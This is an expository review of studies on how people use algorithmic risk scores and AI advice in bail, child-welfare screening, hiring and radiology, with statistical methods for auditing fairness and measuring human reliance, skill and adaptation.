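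Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges and risk scores more widely. In Virginia, judges who departed from a tool's sentencing advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. This might reflect bias or features of the cases that researchers could not see. The first randomized field trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, found no significant effect on judges' error rates, overall or by race or gender. An earlier review of 21 articles also found little evidence that risk scores affect racial groups differently, but found few of the studies to be of high quality.

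### When do people correct an unfair model?

People can correct a model's mistakes only if they recognize them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child-maltreatment hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This finding is about accuracy, but it suggests how overrides might reduce disparity. If a model's errors mostly raise the scores of one group, people who correct those errors will help that group most.

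Cheng and colleagues examined racial disparity in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a tool that scores each report of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Using data from August 2016 to July 2018, they compared the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical policy of following the tool automatically. Under that policy, the share of Black children whose families the county investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. Under the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points, somewhat smaller than before the county introduced the tool.

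In interviews, the screeners said they considered the whole report and adjusted for things the tool could not take into account. That is plausible, but part of the reduction may be mechanical, since any overrides shrink a gap if they are equally common for both groups. To reduce 20 points to 9 in this way, *d* and *u* would have to add to 55%. An auditor could check by comparing how often screeners overrode the tool in each direction for Black and white children.

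A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a higher investigation rate for one group could be justified if its children face greater risk, and that an investigation can harm a family or help it get services. The tool predicted its target outcomes, such as whether a child would later enter foster care, better than the screeners did, but the screeners had other aims. Cheng and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation for the county, which found that introducing the tool had reduced racial disparities in investigation rates but may have worsened disparities in accuracy.

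Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice of both systems equally often. According to the European Commission's summary, human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the first system. The fair system reduced gender bias in participants' choices but not nationality bias, and participants' own biases still affected the results.

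The two settings differ in too many ways to say why one group reduced disparity and the other didn't. The Allegheny screeners had more information, though, because they gathered details about each case before the tool produced a score. A company that gives its reviewers only a recommendation and a short summary should not expect them to reduce disparity as the screeners did.

### A fairness standard that widened the gap

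A model can also meet a fairness standard that doesn't reflect how much its output helps people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studied models that give a list of possible answers instead of just one. The list gets longer when the model is less certain. A method called conformal prediction adjusts the lengths so that the list includes the right answer in a chosen percentage of cases, such as 90%, called the coverage.

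Average coverage of 90% could mean 95% for one group and 80% for another. Other researchers had therefore proposed equalized coverage, the same percentage for every group, as the standard for fairness. To achieve it, the model must give longer lists for the group that is harder to predict and shorter ones for the group that is easier. But a long list is less useful to the person choosing from it, so Cresswell and colleagues predicted that the standard would make final decisions less fair.

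The researchers tested this with 600 online participants, each of whom did one of three tasks. A quarter of the participants had no help, and the rest saw lists that the researchers had made in one of three ways. For each group of people in the photos, biographies or recordings, the researchers estimated how much the lists raised the odds of a right answer. They divided the figure for the most-helped group by the figure for the least-helped. A result of 1 means the lists helped every group equally.

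| Task and groups compared | Ordinary lists | Lists with equalized coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an occupation from a photo (by age) | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Naming an occupation from a biography (by gender) | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Naming an emotion from a voice (by gender) | 1.01 | 1.28 |

In the photo task, equalizing coverage reduced the largest difference in coverage between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6. But the largest difference in average list length rose from 0.75 answers to 3.16. Participants seemed to do slightly worse on photos of older people than with no list, though this drop was not statistically significant.

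The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and the results of all three tasks match them. The evidence is modest, because the table's figures are descriptive and some of the estimates behind them are imprecise. If equalizing coverage made no difference, all three results would still go in the predicted direction about one time in eight.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend making lists equally long for each group instead. Across their experiments, differences in length went with differences in benefit, except with the third kind of list in the biography task. Its average length differed by only 0.01 between men and women, yet it raised the odds of a right answer by 91% for women's biographies and 42% for men's. A developer who made lists equally long would still need to test them with users.

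The type of model can also affect people's decisions. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) asked online workers to pick the four people with a given occupation from eight short biographies, and collected 38,400 judgments. Two of the models that advised them were about equally good at finding teachers, at 86% and 87%. People found 61% of the teachers with advice from the first, a neural network, and 74% with advice from the second, a simpler model that uses the words in each biography, even though the screen looked the same in both cases. Some models reduced gender bias in people's final choices and others increased it, so an auditor would have had to test each model with users to find out its effect.

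### What can an audit of the model certify?

If a company acts on a model's recommendations automatically, an audit of the recommendations is an audit of the decisions. Once people can override them, the auditor needs to know how often they do. Suppose a model recommends the same share *q* of two groups, and people override at most a share *e* of all its recommendations in each group. In the worst case, every override in one group is a rejection and every override in the other is an addition. The ratio of the selection rates can then fall as low as

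$$\frac{q-e}{q+e}$$

For a model that recommends half of each group, this ratio stays above 0.8 only if *e* is below about 5.6%. An auditor who knew that people overrode a smaller share of recommendations than that could certify that the decisions would pass the four-fifths rule. Few of the systems described here would meet that condition. In the Dane County trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. With an override rate of 30% in both groups, the worst-case ratio would be 0.25. Real overrides are unlikely to favor one group so consistently, but an auditor can't learn how consistently they do by testing the model.

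At the other extreme, people may pay so little attention to a model that its fairness hardly matters. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective US university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which model's score to show. Applicants shown with the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the models disagreed substantially.

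The experiment did not test whether either model was fair. An average effect near zero could also include opposite effects for different groups. But if the officers' decisions barely depend on the score, certifying that the score is fair does little to protect applicants, and correcting an unfair score might not help them much either.

Auditing the decisions requires a record of the recommendations and final choices for each group, which gives *q*, *d* and *u*. In the opening example, an auditor could use that record to trace the whole gap to the recruiter's rejections. The auditor still could not tell whether the model had made the recruiter more even-handed or less, because nobody knows whom she would have interviewed without it.

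## How can an experiment separate the AI's effect from people's reactions to it?

An experimenter can find out what the recruiter would have done without the model by hiding its recommendations for a random half of the applicants. The two halves will differ only by chance, so any difference in her decisions larger than chance would produce must come from seeing the recommendations. The randomized trial in the Dane County courts tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment this way.

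The score estimates the risks that a newly arrested person, if released, will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and criminal record but not their race or gender. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation of either a signature bond (release without a deposit) or cash bail (release only after a deposit). As Raji and Liu (2025) explain in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, the one judge who took part saw the score only in even-numbered cases. The judge made every decision, so the county could run the trial without letting an algorithm decide anyone's bail.

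*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The researchers could calculate the AI's recommendation even when the judge didn't see it, so they could compare it with the judge's decision in every case.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
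| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the recommendation was cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, so the score affected who got cash bail more than how many people did. The table also gives a rough estimate of reliance. Without the score, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases. If the judge never abandoned a decision that the score supported, the 5.6-point rise means the judge switched in about 19% of those cases, though the data are consistent with anything from about 6% to 32%.

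### How can anyone tell whether bail was necessary?

Agreeing with the score more often is an improvement only if the decisions get better. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a signature bond as a mistake if the person then got into trouble, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. They could observe the first kind of mistake but not the second, because nobody knows what someone on cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

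The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. The company knew whether its borrowers had repaid but had no repayment data for the applicants its loan officers turned down.

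Randomization solves part of the problem. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 arrestees in each half, the judge gives 750 a signature bond when the score is hidden, and 600 of them stay out of trouble while 150 don't. When the score is shown, the judge gives 740 a signature bond, and 610 stay out of trouble while 130 don't. The judge has made 20 fewer of the mistakes that the trial can observe, which are signature bonds given to people who then get into trouble.

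Unnecessary cash bail, the mistake that can't be observed, must have fallen too. Because the researchers split the arrestees at random, both halves contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 10 more of these people per 1,000 got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, then 10 fewer got cash bail unnecessarily. Together with the drop in visible mistakes, this means total mistakes fell by 30 per 1,000, although the number of unnecessary bail decisions with the score hidden could have been anything from 10 to 250 per 1,000.

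In general, let *F* be the share of all arrestees who get a signature bond and then get into trouble, and *G* the share who get one and stay out of trouble. Let ℓ be the cost of an unnecessary bail decision, where the cost of the other kind of mistake is 1. If *R* is the average cost of mistakes, the effect of showing the score is

$$R_{\text{shown}} - R_{\text{hidden}} = (F_{\text{shown}} - F_{\text{hidden}}) - \ell\,(G_{\text{shown}} - G_{\text{hidden}})$$

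Researchers can observe everything on the right-hand side except ℓ, which is a value judgment. The difference between the judge alone and the judge with the score is therefore identified, even though neither error rate is. This requires that arrestees don't know whether the judge saw the score, since knowing might change how they behave.

Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because no case was decided by the score alone. When the recommendation was cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the researchers could tell which was right from how the person then behaved. They could not tell when only the judge chose cash bail, which happened in 9.4% of cases with the score hidden. If all of those people would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, the score was right every time and the judge was wrong. If none would have, the judge was right every time and the score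 was wrong. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide (twice 9.4). Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed this range by combining outcomes from both halves of the trial and using information about the arrestees.

### What did the trial find?

The preprint *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that showing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on any of the three outcomes. Following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed and, for violent crime, more mistakes overall.

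Whether the results favour the judge alone over the score alone depends on ℓ, which is how many times as bad unnecessary bail is as wrongly giving someone a signature bond. They favour the judge alone when ℓ is at least 1.63 for missed court dates, or at least 0.35 for violent crime. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which is better. The results didn't favour the score alone at any value of ℓ from 0.01 to 100.

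The violent-crime comparison puts the score at a disadvantage. Only 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, but the formula recommended cash bail in about 36%, partly because it also takes the other two risks into account. Most of those recommendations probably count as mistakes when violent crime is the only outcome. The definition of a mistake also ignores whether bail helps. If a person would miss court with or without cash bail, imposing it counts as correct even though it doesn't change the outcome.

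Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3 the facts behind the score and asked it to choose between cash bail and a signature bond. Llama 3 also would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Because Llama 3 is now old and the researchers used only one prompt, this result is mainly useful for showing that data from one trial can help evaluate a system that wasn't part of it. The trial data were also interim, covering about 40% of the cases enrolled.

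### Does reliance depend on the experiment?

All these comparisons assume that the judge's decision in one case doesn't depend on whether the score was visible in earlier ones. Raji and Liu argue that such dependence, called interference, is likely when one person decides many cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in only half the cases might ignore it altogether, or might learn its patterns and apply them to the cases where it is hidden.

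Raji and Liu model the judge's responsiveness, which is the same as reliance, as something that changes during the experiment. It starts from a baseline *b* and then depends on the judge's earlier cases in one of three ways:

- **Exposure:** reliance rises with the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw the score.
- **Capacity:** reliance falls as the judge sees more high-risk scores, because a court can act on only so many warnings.
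- **Trust:** reliance falls as the judge sees the score make more mistakes.

Each of these produces interference. Suppose the exposure model has a baseline of 0.3, and reliance rises by *a* = 0.4 times the share of cases with a visible score. Two judges reach their 100th case, which is the same for both, and see the same information, including the score. One saw the score in 90 of the previous 99 cases and the other in 10. Because of these different histories, if the recommendation differs from what they would have decided alone, the first will follow it 66% of the time and the second 34%.

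The estimated effect of the score then depends on how the experimenter randomizes it. Let ρ be how much more often the formula recommends cash bail than judges would impose it on their own. The bail rate rises by ρ times the judges' reliance on the formula, or by the full ρ if they follow every recommendation.

When the experimenter randomizes case by case, every judge sees the score in about half of their cases, and reliance settles at *b* + *a*/2. When the experimenter randomizes by judge, some judges see the score in every case and others never do. Reliance among the first group is *b* + *a*. The two experiments estimate

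$$E_{\text{case}} = \left(b + \tfrac{a}{2}\right)\rho \qquad E_{\text{judge}} = (b + a)\,\rho \qquad E_{\text{judge}} - E_{\text{case}} = \frac{a\rho}{2}$$

With *b* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, the score raises the bail rate by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, in the first experiment. In the second, it raises the rate by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 21 points. A court that plans to show judges the score in every case needs the second figure.

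The difference reverses in the capacity model. If half of the scores are high-risk and the other numbers stay the same, reliance is 0.2 when the experimenter randomizes by case, so the estimated effect is 6 points. Randomizing by judge lowers reliance to 0.1 and the estimated effect to 3 points. An auditor who knows only that a trial randomized by case therefore can't tell whether its result is too low or too high.

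In Dane County, the judge's reliance of roughly 19% comes from a trial that showed the score in half of the cases. Under the exposure model, that figure is *b* + *a*/2, and the trial can't separate *b* from *a*. If the judge always saw the score, reliance would stay at 19% with a baseline of 19% and no effect of exposure, but it would double to 38% with a baseline of zero and *a* = 0.38.

The finding that the score didn't improve decisions is more robust. Decisions based on the score alone were harsher than the judge's and no more accurate, so relying on the score more would probably not have helped unless the judge also got better at telling when it was right.

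Raji and Liu tested their argument in semi-synthetic experiments, which kept the real cases and recommendations from the Dane County data but simulated two or three judges who behaved as the models assume. In the exposure experiment, changing how often each simulated judge saw the score altered the score's estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but barely altered it for white men. Non-white women made up only 8% of the cases, and the simulation treated all the real judge's decisions as unaided, although the judge had seen the score in half of them. The results show how much interference could matter if real judges behave as the models assume, but they give no evidence that judges do.

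The trust model also fits this court poorly because it requires the judge to learn how each case turned out before deciding the next one. Raji and Liu acknowledge that it doesn't apply when outcomes arrive later or when the decision makes them impossible to observe, and both happen with bail.

### Could the original test have detected interference?

In the trial's original report, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues tested for interference. They measured how strongly the judge's decisions were associated with whether the score had been visible in cases on earlier dates, since they didn't know the order of cases within a date. Then they repeatedly redrew at random which cases had a visible score and measured the association again. It was at least as strong as the real one in 71% of the redraws, so they found no sign of interference.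 Ben-Michael and colleagues cite this test in support of their assumption, and say they also limited their analysis to first arrests to make it more credible. This excludes later cases involving the same person, but what the judge learned from one arrestee's case could still affect decisions about other arrestees.

Raji and Liu reply that the test can't detect the interference in their models. If the judge sees the score in half of the cases, the share of past cases in which the judge saw it soon settles near 50%, and it stays there when the assignments are redrawn. The test needs some histories in which the judge saw the score much more often than in others, and the trial produced hardly any.

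A quick calculation supports them. After 100 cases, the share typically differs from 50% by about 5 points. With *a* = 0.4, that changes reliance by 2 points. In Dane County ρ was about 11 points, so the bail rate would change by about 0.2 points, far too little to detect in 1,891 cases. A test like this could in principle detect a judge who reacts strongly to the last few hearings, because exposure varies more over short runs of cases, but it is not useful evidence against a slow change in reliance that then levels off.

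Imai and colleagues seem to accept part of this criticism. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) report in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that Imai's team had already acknowledged that the test might lack statistical power.

### Four effects instead of one

Raji and Liu show that "the effect of the score" is ambiguous when people adapt to it. Wang and Baiocchi respond by defining four effects, each of which compares the same decision under two different histories. Imagine a doctor's 100th case, and suppose we knew how accurate she would be after each of four histories:

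| Earlier cases | 100th case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 70% |
| No AI | AI | 74% |
| AI | AI | 80% |
| AI | No AI | 67% |

The **global effect** is the difference between always having the AI and never having it, 80 − 70 = 10 points. Most trials implicitly aim to measure this. The **immediate effect** is what the AI adds the first time the doctor uses it, 74 − 70 = 4 points. The **habituation effect** is how much earlier use changes her performance when she has the AI, 80 − 74 = 6 points. The **skilling effect** is how much earlier use changes her performance when she no longer has it, 67 − 70 = −3 points. A negative skilling effect means she has lost some of her own ability.

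The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the 74% cancels:

$$(80 - 70) = (74 - 70) + (80 - 74)$$

This comes closest to separating an AI's effect from people's reactions to it, but doesn't do so completely. Even the immediate effect includes a reaction, since the doctor must decide whether to follow the AI's advice. The immediate effect excludes only what she has learned or unlearned from using the AI before.

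The immediate effect and habituation can have opposite signs, and what a hospital should do depends on which one is negative. If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, doctors need time to learn the tool and could practise on old cases first. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, the benefit is wearing off, and doctors may have come to accept everything the AI suggests or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the doctors to find out why. An auditor with a log of the AI's recommendations could also check whether doctors are following more of the bad advice or less of the good advice than before.

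Few trials examine whether an algorithm's effect changes with use or persists after people lose access to it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, published in 246 papers since 2023, that compared decisions with and without an algorithm's help. In every trial, at least one person used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined either question. The count is approximate because Elicit, an AI research tool, did the screening and the first round of data extraction. One of the researchers then checked the extracted data and changed this item in 36 cases.

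Of the 274 trials, 189 randomized people and 52 randomized case by case, so case-by-case randomization is less common than the dispute about Dane County might suggest. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots also randomized people, but participants had little chance to adapt.

### The stepped double wedge

No doctor can have all four histories, so an experimenter has to assign them to different doctors. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design called the stepped double wedge, in which some people always have the AI, some never do, some start using it partway through and some stop. (An ordinary stepped wedge trial staggers only the starts.) With four cases per person, there are eight schedules:

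| Schedule | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start at case 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start at case 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start at case 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop at case 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stop at case 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop at case 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

At case 3, people on "always" and "stop at case 4" have had the AI for every case so far, while people on "never" and "start at case 4" have not had it. Comparing these two groups gives the global effect. People on "start at case 3" are using the AI for the first time. Comparing them with the group that has never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with the group that has always had it gives the habituation effect. People on "stop at case 3" have just lost the AI, and comparing them with the group that has never had it gives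 the skilling effect.

The experimenter assigns people to schedules at random, so each comparison is unbiased as long as people don't influence one another. Wang and Baiocchi also derive how many people to put on each schedule to minimize the worst-case error in the four estimates.

The disadvantage is that most comparisons use only some of the participants. If all eight schedules have equal numbers, everyone contributes to the global effect at case 1, but only three-quarters do at case 2, half at case 3 and a quarter at case 4. A trial that gave half of the participants the AI throughout would use everyone at every case and so estimate the global effect more precisely, but it couldn't divide that effect into immediate and habituation effects or measure skilling.

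### When is avoiding the bias worth the cost?

Randomizing case by case is often more precise still, because each person decides some cases with the AI and some without, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. But it is biased if people adapt. Wang and Baiocchi work out the bias for three simple kinds of adaptation. For people who come to agree with the AI more often, the bias in a long trial approaches

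$$-(1-p)(2\mu - 1)\,\beta$$

where *p* is the share of cases with the AI, μ is the AI's accuracy, and β is how much constant use would raise the chance of agreeing with it. The middle term converts agreement into accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time makes the decision right in 80% of the extra agreements and wrong in 20%, a net gain of 0.6 per agreement. With *p* at one half, the formula has the same structure as Raji and Liu's *a*ρ/2, but it measures correct decisions instead of bail.

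Here are the biases for an 80% accurate AI that people have in half of their cases, with β at 0.2 in size:

| How people adapt | Bias in the estimated gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| They agree with the AI more often | −6 points |
| They agree less often after seeing it make mistakes | +1.2 points |
| They learn to tell its good advice from its bad | −10 points |

The trial is most misleading in the last row, where people are learning to use the AI well. Wang and Baiocchi call the first kind of adaptation "automation bias", but in their model it improves decisions whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

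A noisy unbiased estimate can be further from the truth than a biased one. In simulations of people who agree with the AI more and more, the double wedge had a smaller total error than case-by-case randomization only in trials with more than about 175 people when β was 0.2, 833 when it was 0.1, and 3,678 when it was 0.05. For people who lose trust after mistakes, the threshold was about 5,800 people even when the effect was strong. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. These thresholds depend on the simulation's other settings, but they suggest that many researchers who want only the global effect would do better to accept some bias. The double wedge is impossible with a single judge, as in Dane County.

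An auditor with few people available could have all of them judge the same cases, as multi-reader studies in radiology do. This helps separate differences between people from differences between cases, but it doesn't remove the effect of people having used the AI before.

People may also influence one another. Doctors discuss whether a tool is useful, and if one of them sends more patients to intensive care because of it, fewer beds are left for the others' patients. The experimenter may then have to assign whole hospitals to different schedules, and a trial with 200 doctors in eight hospitals would have only one hospital per schedule.

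Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial and gives one recommendation per case. Chatbots can break both assumptions, since their answers depend on what the user writes and some adapt to the user over time. If a doctor has learned to include the important symptoms by her 100th conversation, the chatbot will give her better advice than it would give a beginner with the same patient. The habituation effect would include both the better advice and any change in how she uses it. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to save the chatbot's answers and score them separately from the doctor's decisions.

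## How can human skill, reliance and noise be estimated?

Wang and Baiocchi's example assumed that the doctor's accuracy was known after each history. In practice, an auditor has to estimate such figures from a limited number of people and cases, and people's results differ for several reasons at once. One radiologist may gain more from an AI than another because she is better at using it, because she got easier cases, or because she was tired on the day she worked without it. Statistical models can separate these causes only with assumptions, and models that explain more usually need more assumptions.

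### Differences between people, cases and occasions

Suppose five radiologists each read 200 scans with an AI and another 200 without it, and are right about 80% of the time. With the AI, their accuracy changes by 12, 8, 1, −2 and 6 percentage points, an average gain of 5.

The auditor could pool the 1,000 readings in each condition and treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points, so on this calculation the AI clearly helps.

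But the readings came from only five radiologists, whose gains have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 2.5 points. With so few people, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about −2 to 12. The narrow interval applies only to these five radiologists. A hospital that wants to give the AI to the rest of its staff needs the wide one, which applies to radiologists like these five. That interval includes zero, so the AI may make no difference.

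A variance components model shows where the uncertainty comes from. It divides the gain *G* of person *i* on case *j* on occasion *k* into parts:

$$G_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + c_j + (ac)_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here μ is the average gain, *a* is how much more this person gains than others, and *c* is how much more the AI helps with this case than with others. The term (*ac*) is this person's particular response to this case, and *e* is variation from one occasion to another. If *I* people read the same *J* cases *K* times in each condition, the estimated average gain has a variance of

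$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{ac}^2}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJK}$$

More cases and repetitions shrink every term except the first, which shrinks only with more people.

Radiologists call this design a multi-reader multi-case study. Having everyone read the same cases separates *a* from *c*, and repeated readings separate the last two terms. Without repeated readings, an auditor can't distinguish a radiologist who always misses a certain fracture from one who missed it once. The model assumes that the people and cases are random samples of those the auditor cares about, and that reading a scan once doesn't affect how someone reads it the next time.

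In the example, chance alone would give each radiologist's gain a standard deviation of 4 points, or a variance of 16. The observed variance is 31, so about half of it seems to reflect real differences between the radiologists. Five people are too few to be sure, because even if they all benefited equally, their gains would be this spread out about one time in ten. If the estimate is right, and ignoring differences between cases, 20 radiologists reading 200 scans per condition would give a standard error of 1.2 points. Five radiologists reading 800 each would do the same number of readings but give a standard error of 1.9 points.

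Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger experiment of this kind. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, sometimes with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They collected 41,920 judgments and calculated standard errors that allow for related errors by the same radiologist or about the same patient.

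One group of 33 radiologists read each of 60 patients' X-rays four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings. The researchers checked whether the radiologists remembered earlier sessions, and found that the radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

The AI did not improve the radiologists' assessments on average, but 48% of the radiologists did better with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis by Yu and colleagues, which found that experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict who would benefit. So a hospital can't assume its radiologists would get the average result, and it can't predict which of them would benefit.

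### Skill and caution

An accuracy score combines how well people can tell sick patients from healthy ones with how ready they are to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each case gives the person some amount of evidence, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 for healthy patients and on *d*′ for sick ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The person raises the alarm when the evidence exceeds a threshold *c*. If *H* is the share of sick patients who trigger an alarm and *F* is the share of healthy ones who do,

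$$H = \Phi(d' - c) \qquad F = \Phi(-c) \qquad d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means more caution about missing disease.

Suppose a doctor working alone detects 84% of cancers and correctly clears 84% of healthy patients. With an AI, she detects 93% but clears only 69%. Her *d*′ is 2 in both cases, so the AI has made her more willing to diagnose cancer but no better at telling cancer patients from healthy ones. An auditor who looked only at detected cancers would report an improvement, while one who looked only at accuracy would report a fall from 84% to 71% if 10% of her patients have cancer.

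Data from emergency departments show how far accuracy and discrimination can diverge. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) compared physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding with a rule that admits anyone above a chosen cut-off on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. An admission counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. The last column adds *d*′, calculated from the paper's figures.

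| | Admitted patients who needed it | Discharged patients who didn't | Accuracy | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 99% | 24% | 55% | 1.6 |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 98% | 33% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 73% | 84% | 79% | 1.6 |

The first two columns of figures are shares of the patients who needed admission and of those who didn't. The physicians were 24 points less accurate than the rule with a cut-off of 7, but distinguished between the two groups about equally well. They admitted 86% of patients, presumably because sending home someone with a serious bleed is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. The estimate of the physicians' *d*′ is imprecise, since rounding of the 99% figure alone means it could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 1.9.

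This calculation requires the right answer for every case. It also assumes the bell curves have the same spread, which a single pair of rates can't test, because some *d*′ and *c* fit any pair exactly. If the spreads differ, a change in caution can look like a change in skill. Asking people how confident they are helps, since each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold. Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists for a probability of disease and calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher probability than a random healthy one. This measure doesn't assume bell curves. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists.

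In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) separate radiologists' skill at diagnosing pneumonia from their preferences, even though some of the right answers are missing. Missed cases may be discovered later when patients get worse, but nobody learns which of the treated patients never had pneumonia. The analysis is possible because patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random.

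Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 such patients. One diagnoses 140 and misses 10, and the other diagnoses 200 and misses 20. If they were equally skilled, the one who diagnosed more patients should have missed fewer. The auditor can also compare their false alarms. If *D* is the number diagnosed, *M* the number missed and *S* the number who really have pneumonia, the number of false alarms is

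$$D - (S - M) = D + M - S$$

As in the bail trial, random assignment lets the unknown number *S* cancel out of the comparison. The second radiologist had 220 − 150 = 70 more false alarms. But without *S*, the auditor doesn't know how many false alarms either radiologist had, which is one reason Chan and colleagues describe skill and preferences as only partially identified.

Real radiologists showed the same pattern. In *Selection with Skills*, an early version of the study, Chan reports that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it in a larger share of the patients they cleared. The trade publication Health Imaging reports that the study covered 4.67 million X-rays and that skill accounted for 39% of the differences in diagnosis and 78% of the differences in missed cases.

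Skill also affects how cautious people choose to be. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so less skilled ones diagnose more patients as a precaution. If an AI made these radiologists more skilled, they might diagnose fewer patients while caring just as much about missed cases. An auditor who saw only the drop in diagnoses could mistake it for carelessness.

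Agarwal and colleagues could estimate preferences more directly because their radiologists gave both a probability and a decision about follow-up. The median radiologist acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed case. Someone with those preferences should recommend follow-up when the probability of disease is above one third.

### Ability alone and ability with an AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, ask whether being good at a task and being good at doing it with an AI are the same ability. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In simplified form, the model is

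$$\text{Alone: } \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i - \beta_j \qquad \text{With the AI: } \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \kappa_i - \beta_j$$

where *p* is the probability that person *i* answers question *j* correctly, θ is the person's solo ability, κ is their ability with the AI, and β is the question's difficulty.

Someone with a solo ability of 0 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 1. Suppose she gets half of the easier questions right alone and half of the harder ones right with an AI. The AI has raised her success rate on the harder questions from the expected 27% to 50%, so the model would estimate her κ at 1. Comparing her raw scores would miss this improvement because both are 50%.

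To separate skill, reliance and noise, an analyst needs many people to answer overlapping sets of questions, some alone and some with the AI. The simple version of the model also assumes that the relative difficulty of questions is the same with and without the AI. This is doubtful, because long multiplication is hard for most people but easy for anyone with a calculator. If many of the questions people answered with the AI were arithmetic, the model would overestimate how well they work with an AI in general.

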